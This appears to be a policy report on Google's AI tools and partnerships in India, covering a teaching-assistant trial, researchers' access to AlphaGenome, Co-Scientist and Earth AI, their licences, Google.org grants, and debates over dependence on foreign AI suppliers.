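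Teaching materials that look good may still make a lesson worse. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teachers at a Turkish school chain, most of whom used it to prepare lecture material and exercises. Students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Average achievement did not change, but students of the weaker teachers did worse and lost confidence.

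The trial ran for 10 weeks with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). Sungu suspects that strong teachers revise what the AI gives them and weak ones use it as it is, but the researchers could not confirm this because they did not observe lessons or examine the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of this assistant compared with whatever those teachers chose for themselves.

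There is less evidence from India. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes an assistant for lesson planning in schools with few resources. Teachers there had spent 45 to 90 minutes on the plans their superiors require for the record, and they told interviewers that the assistant saved them a lot of time. Almost 88 per cent opened it on a smartphone, which could be a problem for ATL Saathi, a desktop application.

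A trial in Rajasthan's government schools has a more rigorous design but no published results yet. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026) randomly assigned 43 schools to revise maths and science with or without a customised GPT. Teachers ran it on a smartboard and students never used it directly, much as with ATL Saathi. Before the first test, 7 of the 22 schools with the AI withdrew because the government had assigned their teachers to update the electoral roll.

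### From lesson plans to circuits

The time saving seems the most likely of these results to carry over, since teachers would otherwise have to write project plans themselves too. The quality result is harder to transfer. Experts can judge a lesson plan by reading it, but a wiring diagram can look sensible and still have two wires swapped, so someone has to build the circuit to check it.

The Turkish result is a particular concern for the tinkering labs, where few of the teachers in charge know enough electronics to revise a circuit diagram. But they can test a circuit, unlike a history worksheet, by seeing whether the light comes on. If it doesn't, they still have to work out whether the diagram, the battery or a loose wire is to blame.

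A small loss of motivation could also matter more in a lab than in a maths class, because a bored student can stop coming to a lab that isn't on the timetable.

The gain of 0.26 from Sierra Leone should not be applied to ATL Saathi, because the students in Sierra Leone used Gemini themselves and then took a maths test. Any benefit in the labs would have to show up in what students can build.

### A trial for the pilot schools

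Google and the Atal Innovation Mission could measure this by randomly choosing 50 of the 100 pilot schools to start with ATL Saathi and giving it to the other 50 a year later. They would select government and private schools separately so that both groups have the same proportion of each. If all 100 already have the application, the same design would work for the next schools to receive it in the expansion to 10,000.

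Testers who don't know which schools have ATL Saathi would visit all 100 schools at the start and end of the year with identical kits. Thirty students at each school would try to find a fault in a circuit and build a simple alarm, without AI or help from a teacher. The testers would score whether the alarm works, whether the wiring is safe and whether the student can explain it. Teachers would record their planning time, and students would rate how much they enjoy the lab. Engineers would build a random sample of the circuits that ATL Saathi had suggested and count the failures.

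The analysis should keep every school in its assigned group, even if the teacher never opens the application. Otherwise it would compare keen teachers with the rest. Barshay describes this problem in Arizona, where students who regularly used an AI maths tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The regular users may just have been more motivated.

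A standard formula gives the smallest effect that such a trial could reliably detect, meaning with an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

smallest effect = 2.8 × √((4 / schools) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / students per school))

Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that is between schools rather than between students in the same school. Fab AI's plan for its second Lucknow trial uses 0.241 for classrooms, which is a reasonable first guess for ρ. With 100 schools and 30 students in each, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.29 standard deviations. That figure would fall to about 0.22 if the test at the start of the year predicted 40 per cent of the variation in final scores.

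The pilot could therefore detect an effect as large as Sierra Leone's, but would probably miss one as small as Tennessee's. Detecting an effect of 0.07 would take about 1,000 schools, a tenth of the network, plus extra schools in case the government assigns some teachers to electoral roll work.

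## What reached Indian researchers by December 2026

When Google DeepMind promised Indian scientists access to AlphaGenome in February 2026, those at universities and public institutes could already use it for free. Parts of Earth AI were also open to them. AI Co-scientist was still mostly closed. Google began opening it in May through a public sign-up page, without mentioning ANRF.

| Tool | Before 18 February 2026 | Later additions |
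|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | Free API and downloadable weights, both for non-commercial use | Atlas of ready-made predictions, link to Google's AI agents |
| AI Co-scientist | Selected testers and collaborators | Sign-up for individual researchers |
| Earth AI | Satellite embeddings and farm APIs, other models for approved testers | Sample data for selected academics, wider access to farm models |

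### AlphaGenome was already open

Google DeepMind (2025) offered the AlphaGenome API to non-commercial researchers on 25 June 2025, the day it introduced the model. By January 2026, more than 3,000 scientists had adopted the API, which handled about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). The company released the weights on 28 January, three weeks before the announcement in New Delhi. Scientists can get them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, by logging in, filling in a form and accepting the terms. Hugging Face processes these requests immediately, so a partnership could not have made access faster.

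Access to the AlphaGenome weights depends mainly on a researcher's employer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow universities, nonprofits, research institutes and government bodies to use them, but not companies, even for non-commercial work. The terms also exclude residents of countries under a US embargo, which doesn't affect India. Geneticists at Indian public institutes therefore qualified before the summit.

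The start-up can instead license a version of AlphaGenome from Google Cloud, which quotes the fee on request. The start-up would also pay for the GPUs. According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers can run this version but can't fine-tune it.

Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends the API for analyses that need thousands of predictions, so the weights are more useful for a large Indian project. GenomeIndia's researchers found nearly 130 million variants. At one second each, a single GPU would take about four years to score them all, and 100 GPUs about 15 days. Since September, most of that work has been unnecessary because the AlphaGenome Atlas covers every possible single-letter change. The Atlas is free for non-commercial use, and Google DeepMind plans to offer commercial access through Google Cloud, The Next Web (2026) reported.

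The partnership therefore added no visible access to AlphaGenome. It could still offer more than the standard terms do, such as higher query limits, permission for ANRF's company partners to use the model, or a promise to keep the API free. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) currently allows Google to introduce fees with a month's notice. Users also can't share their login credentials, even within an organisation, so ANRF couldn't open one account for all its grantees.

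### Co-Scientist and Earth AI

A partnership could have made more difference with AI Co-scientist, because Google was still choosing who could use it. In December 2025, Google started a program for the American national laboratories that Brookhaven National Laboratory calls an "accelerated access program". A similar programme in February would have given ANRF's researchers access three months before the public.

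Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced the wider opening on 19 May, names no Indian institution. It lists the American laboratories and two companies, Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science, among the organisations trying a business version. This is weak evidence that no Indian institution was involved, since Google DeepMind also worked with researchers from over 100 institutions and named only a few of them.

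Individual scientists can register their interest on the Google Labs website. *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, said Google would open access gradually. Neither announcement gives the number of places or a list of eligible countries, so it isn't clear how many Indian scientists have access. *Gemini for Science* also introduced Science Skills, which connects AI agents to more than 30 life science databases and tools, including the AlphaGenome API. This may help biologists who don't write their own code, though they could already use the API.

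Earth AI is harder to assess because access differs for each part. The yearly AlphaEarth embeddings were already available in Earth Engine, Google's platform for satellite data. R&D World reported that the imagery, population and environment models were open only to "Trusted Testers" on Google Cloud. The Decoder's *Google integrates Earth AI and Gemini language models* describes the testers as selected companies. Google also took applications to test the geospatial reasoning agent and pointed nonprofits to separate non-commercial programmes. An Indian climate scientist could therefore use the embeddings but needed Google's approval for much of the rest.

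Earth AI access does not seem to have changed specifically for ANRF's researchers since the February promise. Google Maps Platform took applications until 1 September 2026 from academics for a free sample of AlphaEarth data, and preferred people with Earth Engine experience. In October, Google announced wider access to its farm models for developers, start-ups and researchers, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind ties up with ICRISAT to develop plant genome atlas* (2026). The October announcement comes closest to the February promise, but Google was already offering Indian users free farm data before its partnership with ANRF.

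### Whether the licences fit ANRF's open-release rule

ANRF's grantees need more than access, because they must release an open model or dataset under ANRF's licence. ANRF invites companies to build on these releases. AlphaGenome's terms hinder such releases because the weights come with non-commercial terms that users must pass on to anyone who receives a modified version. Only the code is open source, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although SiliconANGLE's headline describes the model that way.

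The table compares five things a team might release with ANRF's requirement, assuming that Google's standard terms apply.

| Possible release | Fit with ANRF's licence |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome fine-tuned on Indian data | Poor: the team may publish it, but only under Google's non-commercial terms |
| A new model trained to imitate AlphaGenome | Poor: Google forbids this with the API, and its terms also cover an imitation made with the weights |
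| AlphaGenome's predictions for Indian variants | Poor: the dataset must carry Google's terms for outputs |
| Laboratory measurements of variants that AlphaGenome ranked highly | Probably good: the measurements are the team's own |
| A model trained from scratch with AlphaGenome's code | Good: Apache 2.0 allows commercial use |

A team can therefore use AlphaGenome in an AI-SE project as long as its main release doesn't derive from the weights or predictions. This would be enough for many geneticists, who mainly need help choosing which variants to test in the laboratory. A team that wants to release an Indian version of AlphaGenome would have to train its own model, which is expensive, though AI-SE grants cover GPU time.

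ANRF's rule on outside partners creates another difficulty if the partner is a start-up, because the scientists can't send it AlphaGenome's predictions directly. Google lets companies receive such material only indirectly, for example through a scientific publication or an open-source release. A nonprofit partner would avoid the problem. The start-up could also use the paid version, but that runs on Google Cloud's GPUs. ANRF pays for GPU time only through the IT ministry's service, so someone else would have to cover the bill.

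Google can also end a user's right to AlphaGenome and require that user to delete every copy and stop distributing it. But ANRF wants teams to deposit their work in public repositories, where others can rely on it.

Google and ANRF could solve this with a separate licence for AI-SE projects, and may have agreed on one privately. ANRF might also make exceptions. It tells applicants that all outputs must use its own licence, but the same page also mentions "approved open-source licenses" in the plural. A non-commercial licence would be a large exception, though, because open-source licences normally allow commercial use.

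The other two tools raise fewer problems. Co-Scientist produces hypotheses as text, not models or datasets. Google Cloud's usual preview terms stop customers from disclosing a product's output to third parties, which would be awkward for a scientist who wants to publish, but its *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* appear to exempt both Co-Scientist and AlphaGenome. The yearly AlphaEarth embeddings have a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse with credit, so a team could train a crop or flood model on them and release it openly.

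### ANRF's side of the promise

Google also promised to support hackathons and contests and to enable training and mentorship. ANRF's AI-SE page lists no such activity with Google and no call for researchers who want to use the three tools. The mission's climate hackathon in the spring had other co-organisers.

This is only an omission from one public page. ANRF has many other programmes, and it or Google may have trained researchers without advertising it there. Still, an Indian scientist who reads the page would learn that Google is a partner, but not what to ask for or whom to contact.

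The current AI-SE call should at least create some records. Teams must define each outside partner's role in the proposal, and those invited to submit a full proposal need a letter or memorandum from each partner. If Google joins a project, ANRF will have a document stating the company's contribution. ANRF could publish the number of such projects without revealing anyone's research ideas.

Researchers could also use the call to test Google's tools. One of its 12 challenges covers independent assessments of AI systems' performance and cost, so a team could propose the missing test of AlphaGenome on Indian data.

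### The Google.org science challenge

At the summit, Google announced two Google.org challenges worth $30 million each, one for AI in science and one for AI in government. Researchers, nonprofits and social enterprises could apply to the science challenge.

On 14 October, Johnson (2026) announced in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* that 17 organisations would share $36 million, an average of about $2.1 million each. The total is a fifth more than Google had promised. Recipients can also get Google Cloud credits and six months of free technical help from Google staff.

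Institutions in India lead none of the grant-funded projects listed in Google.org's *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science Recipients*, while institutions in the United States lead eight. Among the other countries in the National Partnerships for AI programme, institutions in the UK and Singapore lead at least one project each, and those in South Korea lead none.

India's absence from the list is disappointing for its scientists but isn't strong evidence of anything more. There were only 17 places worldwide, so most countries were bound to miss out, and the list doesn't show how many Indian teams applied. It names only each team's main institutions, so Indian scientists may be working on some of the projects.

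Nine of the projects are in health and eight in climate and the environment. Two of the health projects are close to what Indian geneticists need. The University of Cape Town is mapping variation in African genes that affect how the body processes drugs, which should help doctors choose safer treatments. The National University of Singapore is building models that predict how genetic variants affect splicing across populations. An Indian team could have proposed either kind of project with GenomeIndia's data, and may still be able to use the methods.

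### Froncort.AI and the government challenge

Froncort.AI, a health company in Pune, received $2.3 million from Google.org in 2026, plus $200,000 in cloud credits, according to Pennic (2026) in *Froncort.AI Secures $2.3M from Google.org*. The money came from Google.org's challenge for AI in government, and Froncort.AI is the only Indian organisation among the 15 recipients listed in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Government Innovation Recipients*. It works with the health ministry's tuberculosis division and Maharashtra's health directorate.

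The project is also the best-documented Indian use of Earth AI. Community health workers in India go door to door looking for people with undiagnosed tuberculosis, and routine campaigns have screened nearly 20,000 people for each confirmed case. Froncort.AI combines local health records with Earth AI's satellite models and data on factors such as crowded housing, poverty and flooding. Its system predicts which 300-metre-wide zones are likely to have undiagnosed cases, then gives health workers a ranked house-to-house route.

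In a validation study with Maharashtra's tuberculosis office, teams using the system found as many cases of lung tuberculosis as conventional campaigns did while screening two-thirds fewer people. The cost per confirmed case also fell by about two-thirds, from about $29,000 to $10,000, so the saving seems to come almost entirely from screening fewer people.

Few of Google's Indian projects have measured results like these, but their strength depends on the number of cases. At one case in 20,000, a campaign that screened 200,000 people would find about ten. Two equally good campaigns of that size could easily find seven and thirteen, so matching totals would be weak evidence that the guided teams missed nobody. The study also compared the whole system with ordinary screening, so showing how much Earth AI contributed would require testing a version that used only local health records.

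Froncort.AI's work began before the February announcement, with funding for the validation study in 2025. ANRF has no stated role in it.

### A sorghum atlas and a climate accelerator

Google DeepMind's clearest new commitment to researchers in India also does not go through ANRF. In October, DeepMind and Google.org announced a partnership with the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT), an international organisation based in Hyderabad. The partners will create an open-access genetic atlas to help breeders find promising combinations of plants, particularly in sorghum, a cereal that copes well with heat and drought. They hope to shorten the breeding of better varieties, which can take a decade of trial and error.

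Google DeepMind will also support a three-year postdoctoral fellowship at ICRISAT to develop tools for studying the genomes of other crops, including chickpea, groundnut and pigeon pea. Google promised this kind of support for early-career researchers through ANRF, but this is a single fellowship.

AlphaGenome makes predictions only for humans and mice, so a plant atlas would need a different model, or at least one trained on plant data. Business Standard does not name the model the partners will use. The atlas should be more widely usable than AlphaGenome if "open-access" includes use by seed companies, but that depends on a licence the partners have not yet explained publicly.

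The month before, Google chose four Indian organisations for a climate accelerator run under Google DeepMind's name, Business Standard's *Google picks 4 Indian startups for inaugural DeepMind AI accelerator* (2026) reported. They make up a quarter of the 16 participants from across the Asia-Pacific region:

- TerraStack, which already used Google's farm APIs, provides information about individual plots of farmland.
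- Varaha Climate uses satellite data and AI to verify farmers' carbon credits.
- Farmers for Forests uses drones to measure the carbon and wildlife benefits of planting trees on small farms.
- Climitra Carbon checks the removal of invasive plants and their conversion into biochar, a charcoal-like material that stores carbon.

Participants in the accelerator receive Google's AI tools, technical support and mentoring for three months. The programme began in mid-September, so it was still running in early December, too soon to expect results. Its participants apply AI to products and field projects, while ANRF mainly funds university scientists, so the accelerator can't substitute for the mentorship promised in February.

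Google also announced in September that it would open new opportunities for research proposals on Manthan, a government platform that connects researchers with companies and other funders. The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser runs Manthan, and the adviser chairs ANRF's executive council, so this could become a practical way for Google to reach Indian universities. The September report does not include a budget or number of projects.

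## The objection that India would depend on a foreign supplier

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned in November 2026 that India could become a "digital colony". Raghavan told a conference in Bengaluru that India exported cotton and imported cloth a hundred years ago, and that now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Raghavan sells a domestic alternative and was talking about foreign AI in general, not about ANRF. But the same worry applies to the partnership, because it encourages Indian scientists to use tools that an American company owns.

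The objection has three premises:

1. Indian research comes to rely on AI tools that run abroad.
2. The tools' owner, or its government, can change the price, the terms or who has access.
3. Meanwhile, Indian alternatives lose users and funding.

If all three are true, India will have little to fall back on when it loses access. Amit Shukla, a foreign ministry official who works on cyber diplomacy, warned that "one fine day, anybody can feel very upset about you and switch it off" (ThePrint, 2026). The columnist Srinivasan (2026) has a more modest goal than Raghavan, arguing in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India should be "the country that cannot be switched off" but doesn't need to win the race to build the best models.

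### What would stop working

Indian scientists can use some of Google's models without relying on Google's servers. A laboratory that has downloaded AlphaGenome's weights can run them on its own GPUs without sending data abroad, and its copy would keep working if Google closed the API. Google could still end the laboratory's licence, but that would probably lead to a legal dispute before it stopped any experiments.

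| Tool | Where it runs | What users keep if Google ends access |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | Google's servers or the user's own GPUs | A working copy, if they downloaded the weights |
| Co-Scientist | Google's servers | Hypotheses they have already received |
| Earth AI's satellite embeddings | Google's servers, but users can copy the data | The years they have copied |
| Earth AI's reasoning agent | Google's servers | Past answers |

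The damage from losing access would also depend on how people use a tool. A geneticist who has already used AlphaGenome to choose 50 variants for the laboratory can finish the experiment without it. A grid operator that needs a new wind forecast every day would notice the loss almost immediately, as would a health office that plans tuberculosis screening with Earth AI. ANRF mostly funds researchers, who can usually wait longer than a public service can.

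Nobody appears to have published a count of Indian researchers who use the three tools, so it is hard to say how much researchers there already rely on them.

### Cases of restricted access

Recent events strongly support the premise that access can change without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a rival of Google DeepMind, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models at the time. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026), an opinion article in ThePrint by Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta.

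The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the problem too minor to justify a recall. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), which Indian users have no say in defining.

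The US government restricted Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The June order left Anthropic's other models available, so Washington wouldn't necessarily cut off every American AI tool. AlphaGenome is a specialised model without the hacking abilities that seem to have worried officials. Tools that run on Gemini are more exposed, because an order against the version they use could stop Co-Scientist, Earth AI's reasoning agent and ATL Saathi together, unless Google moved them to an older version. Co-Scientist might also attract attention because of its subject matter. Google DeepMind had it independently tested for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, then built filters to flag unethical research goals.

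Companies can also restrict access themselves. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, India's second-largest private oil refiner, from its email and cloud services, according to Business Today (2026). The European Union had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is partly Russian-owned. Microsoft restored the services within days. The case didn't involve an AI model, but it shows that an Indian company can lose an American service because of a European decision.

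Google has made a much milder change to Earth Engine, the research platform that holds the satellite embeddings. Since 27 April 2026, Google has limited how much free computing each non-commercial project can use per month. The Community Tier allows 150 hours, measured in Earth Engine's own computing units. Google says the quotas help keep the service fast and free for everyone, which is reasonable, but a scientist who planned a very large analysis in February may have had to change the plan by May.

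As of early December, Google does not appear to have withdrawn any of the three promised tools from Indian researchers.

### Whether Indian alternatives lose out

There is less evidence that foreign tools take users and money from Indian ones. Bernstein, a global brokerage, argues that aggressive pricing and partnerships by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity threaten underfunded Indian model builders, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk*. This is plausible for chatbots, because an Indian company will struggle to sell a product that Google offers for free.

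But Indian developers would be short of money anyway. Sharad Sanghi, who runs the Indian cloud company Neysa, told ThePrint that American investors will put hundreds of billions of dollars into loss-making model builders, and that India doesn't attract this kind of capital.

India seems to have no equivalent of AlphaGenome or Co-Scientist that could lose users today. Free access to these tools could still discourage a team from building one. ANRF's AI-SE funding works against this, because the projects it supports must release open models or data that others in India can reuse. Sarvam may also become a competitor, as it plans a trillion-parameter model for uses that include work on biomolecules.

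Domestic and foreign AI are also harder to separate than the objection implies. Sarvam uses Google's open Gemma models in some of its work on Indian languages, according to *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). In November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs on GPUs in India and offers developers foreign models alongside Sarvam's own.

### The case for using the tools anyway

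Refusing a good tool slows research now, while the supplier may never cut off access. GenomeIndia's researchers already have millions of variants to interpret, and waiting for an Indian AlphaGenome could delay that work by years. Bernstein warns that if India depends on foreign models, its companies may have to work with systems "one or two generations" behind, as Prokerala's *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026) reports. But refusing foreign models today could put India in that position immediately.

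India could use foreign tools and still build its own, so the disagreement is mostly about where to put money and talent. Nandan Nilekani, the architect of the Aadhaar identity system, favours concentrating on useful applications. Raghavan thinks this is short-sighted because a country that only applies other people's models will end up as a consumer. He told Business Today that "you have to look at the long arc". ANRF faces less of a trade-off, since free access to AlphaGenome takes almost nothing from its budget for Indian models.

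Protecting Indian developers also has risks. Bernstein recommends data localisation and government purchasing that favours sovereign AI. A writer in ThePrint replies that India sheltered its industries for decades after independence and they stopped improving. The writer would support domestic AI only for a fixed period and only in areas where India can compete, and would have India keep more than one supplier.

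Using several suppliers would protect scientists if one company raised its prices or closed a service. It would help less against a US government order restricting access, because most of the obvious substitutes are also American. These include Robin, a rival to Co-Scientist, and Borzoi, a rival to AlphaGenome from Google's sister company Calico. Borzoi's weights are public, though, so a laboratory could keep a copy.

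García Herrero and Dutta propose a coalition of countries that would share computing, energy and research, because they think India can't afford a frontier laboratory of its own. In response to the Anthropic order, India and France agreed in June to set up a working group on AI governance, but this falls far short of a shared model that scientists could use if they lost access to Gemini. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar middle course "managed interdependence" and treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, which can differ between chips, data centres and models.

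### Gemini inside Indian data centres

Google has responded to these worries by offering to run Gemini in India. In July 2026 it announced that companies and public bodies could use Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that can run in a customer's chosen data centre. Prompts, answers and the model's weights stay inside that data centre, and the system can work without a connection to the public internet. Google also offered to process requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash within India on its ordinary cloud. It had already offered local processing for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Localizing our cutting-edge AI tools for Indian innovation* (2025).

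Local processing addresses Raghavan's complaint that data leaves the country, at least for customers who choose it, but it gives less protection against a cut-off of service. Rising Kashmir's *The Sovereignty Mirage* points out that American companies still own the Indian regions of their clouds and control the software that manages them, so an order from Washington could stop a program running in Hyderabad. A disconnected system would be much harder to switch off remotely, but its owner would still need updates and a valid licence. Google does not explain in its announcement how long the system would work without them.

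The July offer does not appear to cover the three science tools. Google's announcement doesn't name them, and neither does Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*, which lists what customers can run in each region. That list covers Google's business products, so the omission doesn't prove that Google refuses to host the science tools in India. But the list does include AlphaEvolve, and states that India's region does not support local processing or storage for it.

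The same list shows that local hosting can mean using an older model. Google offers Gemini 3.5 Flash in the Indian region, but Gemini 3.6 Flash only through its global service. Co-Scientist's reliance on web search also makes local hosting harder. Google Cloud offers its tool for grounding answers in Google Search only globally, and a fully disconnected system couldn't search the web at all.

ATL Saathi would be easier to host locally because it already uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google does not seem to have said where it processes teachers' requests. The downloadable AlphaGenome weights already give geneticists more independence than the July announcement does.

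### India's own computing and models

The government's main alternative is the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing and supports Indian models. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 of them large multimodal models (which handle media such as images as well as text) and 8 small language models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The mission had also approved more than 9.3 million GPU hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 hours each, or four and a half years on one GPU.

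The 9.3 million GPU-hours are a lot for a university team but little for a frontier model. The mission's shared pool of more than 34,000 GPUs could supply them in under 12 days. The total may not include the computing given to the 20 foundation models, and the selection of a proposal doesn't mean that a working model exists yet. ANI also reports 62 AI prototypes and 20 deployed solutions but doesn't say how well they work.

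Sarvam has already released a model with 105 billion parameters. García Herrero and Dutta call Sarvam's models, which cover 22 Indian languages, a genuine achievement, but note that India imports every GPU it uses. Most come from America's Nvidia. India has therefore exchanged some dependence on American models for dependence on American chips. This is probably a good exchange, because a chip already in an Indian data centre keeps working when the US tightens its export rules, whereas a supplier can withdraw a hosted model the same day. Business Today (2026) cites an expert who considers a sudden shutdown of installed GPUs unlikely but does not rule out restrictions through software.

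India is also supporting open-source development. In July, developers at a hackathon linked to Bhashini, the government's language technology programme, set out to build local, open-source tools. Bhattacharya (2026), in *India's AI hackathon seeks to build local, open-source tech*, connects the hackathon with the idea of AI as public infrastructure.

Google's open models can be part of this approach. The National Health Authority used Gemma 4 to build Aarogya Setu 2.0, a public health record app. Researchers at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences are adapting MedGemma for leprosy and for sexual and reproductive health, and will share the results with Indian developers. Google can't switch off copies that run on Indian machines, but it can stop releasing new ones. Speakers at the conference where Shukla gave his warning expected open models to plateau soon. Indian developers would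 then have to keep using old versions and fall behind, or rent newer models from abroad.

### Google's commercial interest

India is one of Google's most important markets. Google reported that by February 2026 India was among the top three countries for both the Gemini app and AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of its search engine. It is also spending $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh, which will include its largest data centre outside the United States. The first phase is due to open in 2028, and the state's chief minister has named 15 August, India's Independence Day, as the date (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*).

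Dhruvaraj reports that the hub will serve outside cloud customers as well as Google's own products, such as Search and YouTube. Scientists could benefit if Google hosts research tools there, but the company doesn't appear to have promised this.

Supporters see the investment as a sign that Google is committed to India. In Rediff's *How Google Sees AI Driving India's Economic Growth* (2026), Preeti Lobana, who heads Google India, calls AI "an economic equaliser" that gives small firms the same technology as large ones. The state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, expects well-paid jobs and local manufacturing. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reported that on 1 December Google and the state added a plant to assemble AI computing systems and a three-year energy programme.

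Critics see the partnerships as a way for Google to secure a market. According to Raghavan, each Indian query helps improve a foreign model, which then attracts more Indian users. Free tools for scientists and teachers could serve the same purpose, like the free year of Gemini at American laboratories. Local residents also fear that the hub will use scarce water and power and bring few jobs, and activists want a halt to new data centres in the state until independent assessments are published, according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Google plans to use air cooling and says it has "an obligation to be a good neighbour".

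Google has put $15 billion into buildings in India that it can't move, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the country and is unlikely to cut off Indian scientists by choice. But it would have to obey an American order to do so. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian think tank NatStrat, recommends using the size of India's market to bargain with foreign AI companies. ANRF could use that leverage to ask for a long notice period before Google withdraws a tool, and for the right to keep running the AlphaGenome weights if it does.
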